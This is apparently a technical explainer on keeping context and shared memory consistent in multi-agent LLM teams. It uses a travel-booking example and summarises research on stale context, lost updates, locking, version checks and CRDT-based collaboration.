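A summary is better when the sender can state the job and its boundaries clearly, as in a search for fares. It should include any decisions that the recipient's work must match, and a reference to the full record in case something is missing. Choosing what to include takes judgement, so a summary is risky when the sender doesn't understand the recipient's job.

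A clean start is best for judging finished work that the reviewer can inspect for itself. The team also needs a separate check against the user's request. For the travel team, this gives:

| Job | What the agent should receive |
|---|---|
| Hotels takes over the user's conversation from the Planner | The full conversation |
| Flights searches for fares | The route, dates and flight allowance, with instructions to report both landing times |
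| A stronger model helps after several failed bookings | The full history, including error messages |
| A reviewer looks for problems in the itinerary | The itinerary and access to the airline's and hotel's details |
| A final check compares the itinerary with the request | The itinerary and all the user's messages |

A developer can test these choices by having the agents plan the same trips with different amounts of context. Anthropic started with about 20 queries, because early changes often had large effects, such as raising success from 30% to 80%. Twenty queries are too few to reveal rare omissions reliably, so the developer should deliberately include a late landing, a change of dates and a hotel with restricted check-in hours.

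## What happens when an agent's copy of a fact goes out of date?

Even if every agent on the travel team starts with the facts it needs, some of those facts may change while it works. When an agent reads a file, the program copies the file's text into the agent's context. If somebody later edits the file, the copy stays the same, and the agent receives the old text again on each pass. Search results, database records and messages that quote them work the same way.

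*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example from an online shop. An agent reads in the shop's settings that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, which would have been correct before the edit.

Let $o_i$ be the text an agent got by reading a source $R$ at step $i$, and let $C^j$ be its context at a later step $j$. Then

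$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \text{ and } o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

An observation is stale if it is still in the context but differs from what a new read would return. In the shop example, the context contains 100, but a new read would return 50. Under this definition, even a harmless change to the original, such as a corrected spelling mistake, makes a copy stale.

The definition suits files better than conversations. If the user first writes "12 May" and later "19 May", rereading the first message still returns 12 May. A program that compares copies can detect the change only if the agents took the date from a source that somebody updates, such as the trip file. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests a related problem, in which a search retrieves an old record from a store and puts it in the context.

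### Changing files after an agent has read them

Liu and colleagues built a program called Concord to repair stale text, and tested it on 40 tasks made from HotpotQA questions. For each task, they saved the Wikipedia articles as files and altered at least one fact needed for the answer, such as a name or date. As soon as the agent had read the altered text, the test program restored the file. Rereading the file would return the right fact, but the agent's context still contained the wrong one.

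They compared four arrangements. In the first, the agent got no help. In the second, it got an alert that named the changed file but didn't include the new text. In the third, it had a tool that showed the difference between the old and new text, and it couldn't answer until it had used the tool. In the fourth, Concord repaired the context. They also ran the tasks with files that nobody had altered. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers out of 40, then the tokens used for all 40 tasks:

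| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 / 589,720 | 15 / 408,511 | 24 / 562,851 |
| Alerts | 26 / 609,750 | 23 / 430,712 | 31 / 621,379 |
| Difference tool | 36 / 1,079,420 | 31 / 663,430 | 38 / 903,032 |
| Concord | 40 / 502,596 | 40 / 389,953 | 40 / 524,862 |
| Files never altered | 40 / 285,417 | 40 / 219,753 | 40 / 410,820 |

All three models answered every question when the files stayed the same, so the tasks weren't too hard for them. When GLM had no help, many of its wrong answers repeated the altered name or number exactly. The models may have learned some of the right answers in training, since the questions are about facts on Wikipedia.

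Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the difference tool, and fewer even than the agents without help. The cost savings may be smaller, because editing an earlier part of a context usually stops a model provider from reusing its cached work on everything after the edit.

In this test, a fact the agent needs always changes just after the agent reads it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing repairs, but they don't measure how often agents fail this way in ordinary work.

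### Why alerts weren't enough

Liu and colleagues checked what the agent did after an alert in the GLM runs. It got 17 of 18 tasks right when it read a file again, but only 6 of 22 when it didn't. An agent that doesn't reread has only the old value to answer from. In 14 of those 22 tasks, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer.

The difference tool supplies the new text, but GLM averaged 6.73 steps per task with it, compared with 4.75 with Concord. The old text also stayed in the context next to the correction, which may be why GLM still got nine tasks wrong.

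Models are also poor at judging when to look something up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a tool call after a given time or answer from what it already had. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with people, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Newer models may do better, but it still seems safer for the travel team's program to refuse a booking until Hotels has reread the trip file than to let Hotels decide whether to follow up an alert.

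### How Concord repairs a context

Concord works in three steps:

1. **Registration.** When a tool result enters an agent's context, Concord records its source, the version, the part of the source it covers and its position in the context. It also keeps an index from each source to all the copies, including copies in different agents' contexts.
2. **Invalidation.** When the source changes, Concord finds the copies and checks whether the change overlaps with what each agent read. An edit to line 200 doesn't affect an agent that read only the first 50 lines.
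3. **Repair.** If the edit is small, Concord replaces the old text in place. If it is larger, Concord removes the old text from what the model receives and makes the agent read the source again.

An edit counts as small if the number of tokens stays the same and at most two tokens or a fifth of them change, whichever is more. It also counts as small if the old and new text have a similarity of at least 0.78. Changing the shop's threshold from 100 to 50 would presumably qualify, so the agent's context would contain 50 from then on.

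The tested version of Concord detects a change only if somebody makes it with one particular editing tool. It would miss the change if a shop employee edited the threshold in an ordinary text editor. Liu and colleagues suggest wider monitoring, such as notifications from the operating system or regular checks of a database, but regular checks can miss rapid changes.

They also didn't test databases, several agents working at once, or sources that change repeatedly. Even for tasks just like these, 40 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

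### Conclusions that outlive their source

Concord's most serious limitation is that it doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already based on the old text. If the shop's agent had written "an order of 60 doesn't qualify" before the repair, its context would now contain both a threshold of 50 and a conclusion that contradicts it. A single agent may notice the contradiction because it has both in its context, but in a team the corrected fact and the old conclusion are often in different agents' contexts.

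Suppose the trip file gives the dates as 12–16 May. Flights reads it, finds a flight for €240 and tells Hotels that the user lands on 12 May and needs four nights. Hotels, which never opens the file, finds a room for €520. Budget adds the prices and reports €760. The Planner then changes the dates in the file to 19–23 May:

| Agent | What its context contains | Does Concord repair it? |
|---|---|---|
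| Flights | The dates it read in the trip file | Yes |
| Flights | Its own decision to take the 12 May flight | No |
| Hotels | Flights' message about 12 May | No |
| Budget | A total of €760, with no dates | No |

Concord can't trace the errors in Hotels' and Budget's contexts back to the file, because neither agent read it. Budget's total doesn't even contain a date that could look wrong.

Giving Hotels the file as well might not be enough. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the evidence for a question together with another agent's answer. When agents could answer correctly from the evidence alone, adding the message made them wrong in 11% of cases, and in 32% for the worst-affected combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the agent had copied the other agent's wrong answer. Telling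 agents to prioritise their own evidence didn't help. The wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, not outdated facts, but the recipient would have just as much trouble recognising a stale message.

#### What an old conclusion costs

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how an old conclusion in a single agent's memory affects its answers. A simulated assistant received facts about a supply chain, some of them false, and wrote down conclusions from them. The researchers then corrected the false facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of 462 later questions correctly when the old conclusion stayed in memory beside the corrected fact, and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text wasn't the problem.

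A program could delete every conclusion that depends on a changed fact, but in these tests only about a quarter of those conclusions needed repair. For example, suppose Hotels concludes that the guest can check in because reception will be open and the guesthouse also has a key box. If a delay pushes the arrival past midnight, the conclusion still holds because of the key box.

Chae and colleagues call a set of facts that is enough to guarantee a conclusion a certificate. If $f$ is the rule that produces the conclusion from all the facts $x$, then a subset $S$ is a certificate if

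$$f(x_S, z) = f(x) \text{ for all possible values } z \text{ of the other facts.}$$

Here the key box is a certificate by itself, so the program can record only that link and ignore delays. But if the guesthouse removes the key box, Hotels also has to recheck the arrival time. More generally, a program that repairs a conclusion has to use all the relevant facts, including those it left out of the record.

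In the deepest chains of conclusions, a model that recorded only the facts supporting each conclusion captured about half of the dependencies. Following the links it recorded still reached at least 95% of the conclusions that needed repair, while following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two-thirds.

#### Recomputing everything or tracing the links

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) reports worse results from recorded links. An agent made about 15 decisions on a purchasing, scheduling or resource-allocation job, and the facts then changed four times. When the model recomputed every decision from the current facts, the whole plan was right after 99.4% of changes with GPT-6 Luna and 100% with GPT-6.1 Sol. When it recomputed only the decisions linked to a change, these figures fell to 87.6% with Luna and 73.3% with Sol, and the total cost fell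 by only 3% and 10%, respectively.

An agent that chose supplier A at the start might never have read about suppliers B and C, so if A later became ineligible, the recorded links would not include the facts needed to choose a replacement. On a smaller set of jobs, Retinraj used the same links to pick which decisions to repair but supplied all the current facts for the repair. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 100% with Sol, as Chae and colleagues' rule would suggest, but by less than a percentage point with Luna.

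The travel team makes few decisions, so it should probably redo all of them when the dates change. Tracing links makes more sense when checks take a lot of work and the change happens several steps away. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a software library before publishing it. The library passes because the model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Many conversations later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key, then asks the agent to publish the library. The agent still has a record that the library passed, which was true at the time, and the news about the key didn't mention the library.

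With an ordinary memory of separate facts, agents in these simulations published 62% of the items that should have failed for such a reason. Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, stores the exact versions that each result depends on and withdraws the result if any of them fails. With Tether, agents published 0.3% of these items and made 37% fewer checks than if they had checked everything. But when the user explained the dependencies in a separate conversation from the checks, agents published between 9.4% and 22.1% of these items.

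An agent should therefore record what each result depends on when it produces it. For the travel team, the version numbers on the request can serve as this record if Budget's total also lists the versions behind both prices. The program can then find the outdated total even though Budget never read the trip file.

### Do models notice that a memory has expired?

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested in *STALE* whether models detect outdated facts without such help. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Some questions are directly about whether the user still cycles. Others are based on the assumption that the user does, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The rest are requests that depend on the change,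 such as one for a week's commuting plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of 55.2%. Its score depended heavily on how the question was worded:

| Question | The same fact changes, e.g. a new home city | Another fact changes, e.g. a broken leg ends the cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact but mentions neither | 71% | 55% |

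The low scores in the middle row are worrying for teams, because assignments often contain assumptions. For example, "The user lands on 12 May, so find a room from that night" assumes the old date, and Hotels may accept it even if its context contains the new one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, so newer models may score higher. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems on ten benchmarks, including STALE. No system did best on every performance benchmark, and systems with high performance scores could still do badly on privacy and security.

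Models are worse at answering questions about changed facts when they have to rely on their own notes. Patel (2026) tested this in *Supersede* with 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the full conversation, but 77% when it could keep only 300 characters of notes, updated after each session. In a smaller test of 25 questions with GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% as the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48, and allowing 24 times as many characters of notes didn't help.

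Patel works for a company that sells agent memory, and 300 characters is very little. Some of the errors involved missing facts rather than stale ones, such as an answer that the user had never mentioned any Korean restaurants. But a summary can lose an update that the model would have understood in the original text.

#### An agent that returns to a changed team

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the travel team. One agent leaves with a complete itinerary and returns after four teammates have carried on working. In the paper's example, the team has changed the hotel and the train now leaves at a different time, but other parts of the itinerary are still correct.

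Restoring the agent's whole memory brings back the old hotel, while starting it with an empty memory loses everything that is still valid. TRACE compares the saved memory with what happened while the agent was away and gives the agent only the records it can still use. In a test with conflicting information from teammates, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected at least 98.4% of the rest.

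TRACE didn't consistently help when updates stated outright what they replaced, which is another reason for the Planner to say that the new dates replace the old ones. For less direct changes, a system that revises old memories whenever new information arrives was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% versus 58.9% on a set of STALE scenarios), but it used four times as many tokens.

### When the source is out of date too

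An agent's copy of a fact can match its source exactly and still mislead the agent. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, and returned a month or more later to ask how to spend the evening. The booking record hadn't changed, so it wasn't stale by Concord's definition. In 116 of 346 responses, the model's reasoning noted that the date had passed, but its answer still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

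Most of these errors came from two of the four models whose reasoning the researchers could read, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made none. The errors disappeared when the program added an explicit statement that the appointment date had passed. Comparing two dates takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave this to the model. But when given that statement, the models often wrote as if the user had attended the appointment, which nobody had told them.

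A shared file can also become outdated as the work it describes changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a project's instruction file no longer matched its code. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%, and the existing code in 4.2%. In one reply, Claude Code pointed out the conflict but treated the code as wrong. A team that keeps its trip dates in a file should therefore update the file first, because agents may trust it over newer evidence.

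## What happens when two agents write to the same memory or files at once?

Suppose two agents on the travel team, Flights and Hotels, both open the trip file before either has booked anything. Flights adds its flight and saves the file. Hotels then adds a room to the copy it opened earlier and saves that copy over Flights' version. The file now lists a room but no flight, and neither agent gets an error message. Programmers call this a lost update.

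Databases have had ways to prevent lost updates since the 1970s. They work less well for agents, mostly because agents are so slow.

### Read, generate, write

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) divides an agent's use of shared memory into three phases. In the read phase, the agent receives the values it needs and the list of available tools. In the generation phase, the model works out what to write and which tool to call. In the write phase, the program saves all the new values to shared memory in one step.

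The shared memory can change while the model is generating. *Position* (2026), a paper on simultaneous work by agents, points out that database transactions take microseconds, while a model takes seconds to minutes. Suppose other agents change a record at random moments, on average once every 10 minutes. The probability that it changes during a cycle of $T$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-T/10}.$$

This is less than one in 100,000 for a cycle of five milliseconds, about 5% for 30 seconds, and about 39% for five minutes.

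Khan gives an example much like the travel team. A flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then submits its draft, booking a flight for 14 June. Every part of the system worked as designed and the shared record has the right date, but the user's ticket is for the wrong week.

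Concord repairs outdated text in an agent's context, but it might not help here because the date can change while the model is writing the booking.

### Five ways to go wrong

Khan calls the flight agent's mistake stale generation. Let $r_i$ be the time at which agent $i$ reads a value and $w_i$ the time at which it writes its result. Stale generation occurs if another agent $j$ writes a different value at a time $w_j$ with

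$$r_i < w_j < w_i.$$

Khan describes four other problems, which in the travel team might look like this:

| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A value changes between an agent's read and its write | Flights books 14 June after the trip has moved to 21 June |
| Causal cascade | An agent's work survives although the system has cancelled the work it relied on | The airline booking is undone, but Hotels keeps a room for the night of that flight's arrival |
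| Tool-effect reordering | The effects of an agent's tool calls happen in the wrong order | Hotels means to reserve a room and then pay, but the payment goes through first |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears after an agent has planned to use it | Somebody removes the booking tool while Hotels is drafting its request |
| Split view | Two copies of the shared memory differ | Flights reads 14 June from one server while Hotels reads 21 June from another |

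Split view can't happen in a single store, so Khan handles it separately. The others form a ladder of guarantees, in which each level adds one protection to those below it:

| Level | What it newly excludes | How a program can do this |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | |
| L1 | Stale generation | Lock the values an agent reads, or check them again before it writes |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Record whose results each agent used, and cancel dependent work too |
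| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Run an agent's tool calls one at a time, in the order it issued them |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Keep the tools an agent has read about fixed until it finishes |

The order of the levels is partly a matter of taste. Khan notes that the same four protections could be added in 24 different orders, and a team that handles payments might first want the protection that keeps its tool calls in the right sequence.

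For L1, giving each agent a consistent copy of the memory when it starts isn't enough. The flight agent had one, and 14 June was the right date at that moment. The program also has to make sure the date hasn't changed by the time the agent writes.

Khan used a proof checker to prove that an implementation of each level excludes the problems that level is supposed to exclude. There is less evidence from running agents for the higher levels. L1 and L2 ran with real models, but Khan tested L4 only on artificial schedules. In 120 sessions, a supervisor agent retracted a plan that another agent had already acted on. The result that depended on the plan always survived without L2 and never survived with it.

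#### Tool calls in the wrong order

Tool-effect reordering already occurs in LangGraph. If a model requests several tool calls at once, LangGraph's standard component starts them together, so the fastest one takes effect first. Khan gave models a five-step job that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect out of order. In some, live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time, and its steps always took effect in order.

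The delays in this test were simulated, so the 22 out of 30 is weak evidence about real tools. But a developer would have trouble finding the fault, because LangGraph lists the results in the order the model issued the calls, so the conversation looks right even when the effects happened in the wrong order. Running the calls one at a time fixed every case.

### Lost updates in real software

ByteDance's deer-flow, a widely used agent application built on LangGraph, had a bug that made users' to-do lists disappear when the agents finished working. A later step had returned an update with an empty list, and LangGraph by default keeps only the last value written. Khan reproduced the bug with two to-do items and lost both.

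For this to happen, the later step only had to write to a field it had no new information about, even if the two steps ran at different times.

The fix was a reducer, a function LangGraph uses to combine an old value with a new one. With deer-flow's own reducer, the list kept both items. But the reducer conflicted with another component that had declared the same list in a different format, and removing the reducer brought the original bug back. Every component that writes to a value has to follow the same rule for combining updates, which is hard to arrange when different people wrote the components.

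Simultaneous writes cause heavier losses. Letta, a system that lets agents share blocks of memory, warns its users about lost updates and advises having each agent write to its own section. Khan instead had four agents add a step to one shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, as you would expect if only the last write in each round survived. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a similar test in which four agents writing to one shared entry silently overwrote each other's changes in all 20 trials.

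### Locking and checking

Locking and optimistic checking are the two standard ways to prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent reserves a record before reading it and holds the reservation until it has written its result, while other agents wait. With optimistic checking, agents don't wait. The program records what each agent reads and, just before the agent writes, checks whether any of that data has changed. If it has, the program refuses the write and the agent has to try again.

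Khan first measured how often stale generation happened without either method, in 100 sessions with each of three small GPT-4o teams:

| Team | How it works | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | A planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it and writes a result | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter writes a ticket, a triager sets its priority and an engineer resolves it | 35% |
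| Edit and review | Both agents read a document before either writes | 100% |

The 1% and 100% figures result from how Khan set up the teams, one so that the problem could hardly occur and another so that it had to. Only the 35% figure reflects how the agents happened to behave, and it comes from a single kind of team.

In a second round of sessions, stale generation occurred in 33% of triage sessions without protection, 3% with checking and none with locking. The 3% came from triagers that read an old version of the ticket and passed on a decision without writing to the shared memory. The program missed these cases because it checked only writes. A developer can catch them by checking an agent's reads even when it writes nothing.

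In the edit-and-review team, both methods prevented stale generation by discarding the reviewer's write in every session. The reviewer would have to try again for its work to count, so these low rates don't mean that the team finished its work.

#### What protection costs

Checking added few tokens in these small teams. The clearest increase was about 8%, for the plan-and-execute team, in a test with 30 sessions per method where the program made 5% of writes fail at random. For the other teams, Khan couldn't reliably distinguish any increase from ordinary variation.

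Checking uses more tokens when agents conflict more often, because the work has to be generated again after each failure. In sessions with up to 16 GPT-4o-mini agents, the percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the failure rate, so checking adds about 54% more tokens if half of the attempts fail.

Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both in the triage team. With Claude, a typical session in that team also took twice as long, at 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5. For the other two teams, locking added little or no cost.

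#### Does a stale value change the decision?

Khan assumes that generation is deterministic, meaning that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models don't. The proofs about what the agents read and wrote hold without this assumption. It matters for judging harm, though, because an agent that read an old value might have made the same decision with the new one.

To test whether stale reads change decisions, Khan gave agents the old and new values in otherwise identical contexts. The reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases. The engineer did so in only 18 of 33, because it could often work from the ticket alone. The editor made the same decision in all 100 cases, because it was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read. A program that rejects every stale read would discard a lot of the editor's work unnecessarily.

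It is also unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. Khan searched 600 of the logs collected for MAST, the taxonomy of failures in agent teams, and found no stale generation, but few of those teams had memory that one agent could read while another changed it. When Khan built a team around a shared workspace, following a common pattern from framework documentation, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions. The travel team has a shared trip file, so it is probably closer to the second case.

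### Telling an agent what changed

Giving each agent its own records to write doesn't solve the problem. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. The Repair agent had to find and fix every service running a faulty version. The Release agent had to create a canary, a trial copy of one service, using the same version as the original.

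The Repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, so its list left the canary out. The Release agent read the original service's version before Repair had fixed it, so the canary got the faulty version. The two agents never wrote to the same object and both reported success, but the faulty canary was left waiting for live traffic.

Running the agents one after the other would have avoided this in either order. If Repair had gone first, Release would have copied the good version, and if Release had gone first, Repair would have found the canary and fixed it. Lyu and colleagues therefore aim for serializability, which requires that agents working at the same time produce a result they could also have produced by taking turns.

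They ran the job with several methods:

| Method | Seconds | Canary correct? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 | Yes | Each agent saw the other's finished work, or left its own for the other to find |
| No coordination | 31.8 | No | Both agents used outdated information |
| Locking | 53.1 | Yes | The agents blocked each other, so Release had to start again |
| Optimistic checking | 63.7 | Yes | Release finished, failed the check and redid everything |
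| Notification | 32.8 | Yes | Release learned of the repair and changed one setting |

The paper's own method is notification. When one agent changes something that another has already read, the program adds the new value to the second agent's context. The second agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. This relies on an agent's ability to work out what a change means, which database transactions can't do.

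If agents are notified of every write, they can keep correcting their results forever. Suppose one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$, and another has to set $y$ to half of $x$. Each write makes the other agent's result wrong, so that agent has to write again. CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents at the start and sending notifications only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones. If a lower-ranked agent writes too early, CoAgent undoes the write and reapplies it in the right order. Payments and emails can't be undone, so they have to wait until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

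On ten pairs of tasks chosen to cause conflicts, notification was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 15% more tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns. Optimistic checking was slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens. Agents without coordination were fast but got only 13% of trials right. The overhead was much higher than the 8% in Khan's test because nearly every trial involved a conflict and a failed check discarded all the work on a task.

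Notifications can fail because they depend on the model's judgement. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received the notice and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. That error rate may be acceptable for a draft itinerary, but it's too high for a non-refundable booking. The travel team could use notifications while it plans and a strict check just before it pays.

#### What a final check should test

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three conditions for such a check. The program can refuse an action if anything in the shared memory has changed, if anything the agent read has changed, or only if the change makes the action wrong.

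Suppose Hotels has read the whole trip file and is about to book a room for 19–23 May when the Planner adds a restaurant to the file. The first two conditions would both stop the booking. A check that compares only the city, dates and price limit would let it through. This saves work, but the developer has to decide in advance which facts matter. If they leave out the landing time, the check will also allow a room at a guesthouse that closes before the guest arrives.

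### STORM's version checks for code

Listing the facts that matter to a piece of code is much harder, because an edit can depend on details in many other files. STORM, the system presented in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks everything an agent has read. In STORM, a manager agent divides a programming job among several engineer agents. It assigns them different files where possible, but they all work in the same folder.

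Each file has a version number that starts at 1. An edit then goes through these steps:

1. When an engineer reads a file, STORM returns the text with its version number and records both.
2. When the engineer tries to save an edit, STORM compares the recorded version of every file it has read with the current one.
3. If they all match, STORM saves the edit and adds 1 to that file's version.
4. If any has changed, STORM rejects the edit. It returns the file's current text, a report of what changed in it since the engineer read it, and a list of other files that are out of date.
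5. The engineer gets a short reservation on the file it was trying to edit, so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's work.

The rule is the same as for the version numbers on the travel team's request, with files in place of parts of the request.

Suppose an engineer reads version 3 of *prices.py*, where a function returns a price in euros, and starts writing *invoice.py*. Another engineer then changes the function to return cents, creating version 4. STORM rejects the first engineer's edit to *invoice.py*, even though nobody else has touched that file, because *prices.py* has changed since the engineer read it. If the edit were accepted, the invoices would be wrong by a factor of 100.

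Engineers also write a short comment above each block of code they change, with their name and the block's purpose. Other engineers see these comments when they read the code, so they can learn what a colleague intended without exchanging messages. STORM's prompts include an instruction to keep other engineers' comments.

#### Separate working copies

Many coding teams give each agent a separate working copy of the project, called a worktree in the version-control program Git, so the agents can't interfere with each other while they work. The team merges their changes at the end.

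This delays the conflicts. In the price example, both engineers would finish without noticing a problem, and Git would merge their work without reporting a conflict because they edited different files. Even when Git reports one, the agents have usually built more code on their incompatible choices by then.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python projects. The benchmark removes the code from each project but keeps the tests, and the agents have to write the code again. The mean project score averages the pass rates of the 16 projects, so each project counts equally. The share of all tests passed gives more weight to projects with thousands of tests:

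| Model | Measure | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mean project score | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| | Share of all tests passed | 20.7% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Mean project score | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| | Share of all tests passed | 34.0% | 16.7% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mean project score | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| | Share of all tests passed | 26.8% | 18.5% | 32.3% |

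STORM beat separate copies on both measures with all three models. With Sonnet, its advantage was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on each other, where it scored 70.9, compared with 36.3 for separate copies.

STORM compares less favourably with a single agent. With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent had the higher mean project score, although STORM passed more tests in total. Much of STORM's lead on tests with Qwen came from one large project, *babel*, where it passed 74.2% of the tests and the single agent passed 3.6%. Dividing up the work can also make results worse. On *chardet*, a program that detects text encodings, a single Sonnet agent passed 99.7% of the tests and STORM passed 22.1%.

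STORM also had a bigger budget. The single agent could take 100 steps, while each of STORM's four engineers could take 80 steps on a task and the manager could take 50. Running the whole benchmark with Sonnet cost about $66 for one agent, $212 for separate copies and $292 for STORM. A single agent might have scored higher than 66.4 with a $292 budget.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the version checks, because the comments, which are easy to adopt, may have helped more. When Liu and colleagues removed the comments, STORM's mean project score with Sonnet fell from 82.5 to 70.9, and its share of tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%. That is only two points above the result with separate copies.

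STORM can reject harmless edits too. If two engineers change different functions in the same file, STORM rejects the second save. Engineers can also change files with ordinary shell commands, and STORM detects those changes only afterwards.

### Documents that merge themselves

A program can merge a late edit automatically instead of rejecting it. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) stores data so that everyone's copy ends up the same, whatever order the edits arrive in. Some online editors use CRDTs to let several people type in one document. If two agents insert text in the same place, the document keeps both.

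In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote small web applications this way. One agent writes an outline with a marker for each missing part, and the others claim markers and fill them in. To claim a marker, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds, reads the entry again, and starts work if its name is still there. If two agents claim the same marker, the CRDT keeps one name, and the other agent picks another marker.

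This works only if the copies have synchronised before the agent reads the entry again. According to Pugachev, an update typically took 50 milliseconds to arrive, and one in 20 took at least 200. A 50-millisecond wait may therefore be too short, and two agents could sometimes start on the same part.

All 600 runs finished without a failed merge, but the merged code could still contain duplicate declarations or functions that expected different types of data. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5–10% had such conflicts. The same passage gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These can't be the conflict rates for each group, because both are higher than the overall estimate. They might be each group's share of the conflicts.

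Working in parallel didn't reliably save time. Compared with working in sequence, it was 21% faster at best, on a noughts-and-crosses game, and 39% slower at worst, on a program that displays algorithms. On the three tasks where parallel work was slower, the parallel agents wrote between 82% and 189% more code, which may be the main reason they took longer.

#### Claiming files before editing them

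*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) adds explicit coordination to a CRDT. Before writing to a file, an agent claims it with a tool, which returns an error if a teammate has already claimed it. Agents can also post messages to the team and look up who is working on what.

Collisions are likely without claims. If $N$ agents each choose one of $K$ files independently and at random, the probability that at least two choose the same one is

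$$1 - \prod_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right).$$

With five files, this is 20% for two agents and about 81% for four.

Cho and Lee gave Sonnet 4.6 agents a financial ledger to build, with at least 15 files, and had a language model grade the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working in sequence, as in ChatDev | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents with separate copies, merged later | 0.456 | 12 |
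| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with shared files only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Two agents with shared files and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| Two agents with AgentRoom | 0.669 | 14 |

Automatically merging files seems to have helped only a little by itself. Two agents with shared files scored 0.575, not much more than one agent with half the computing budget. AgentRoom's tools may explain the rise from 0.588 to 0.669, but with so few runs, the rise could also be due to chance.

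The program merged the separate copies in an unusually crude way. If both agents had written a file with the same name, it kept the newer one and discarded the other. A team that merged its work with Git and reviewed the result would probably do better than 0.456.

AgentRoom's clearest benefit was that agents gave up less often. Across four tasks and three models, agents working alone quit after writing little more than an empty outline in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 runs for pairs.

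Adding more agents lowered the average score from 0.669 with two agents to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. By contrast, STORM's mean project score with Sonnet rose from 71.3 to 87.1 when Liu and colleagues raised the limit from two engineers to eight, while the cost rose from $199 to $429. STORM has a manager that divides the work and often uses fewer engineers than the limit allows, which might explain the difference. This is only a guess, because the two systems also did different tasks.

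An AgentRoom claim is weaker than a lock because it doesn't stop other agents from writing to the file. This let agents fix bugs in each other's files in two of six runs that Cho and Lee examined. Announcing claims in a chat is riskier. In one run, two agents announced their files at the same moment, neither noticed the clash, and the finished program passed no tests.

### Conflicts that no version check catches

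A version check can detect that something an agent read has changed, but not that two unchanged facts are incompatible or that the agent should have read something else.

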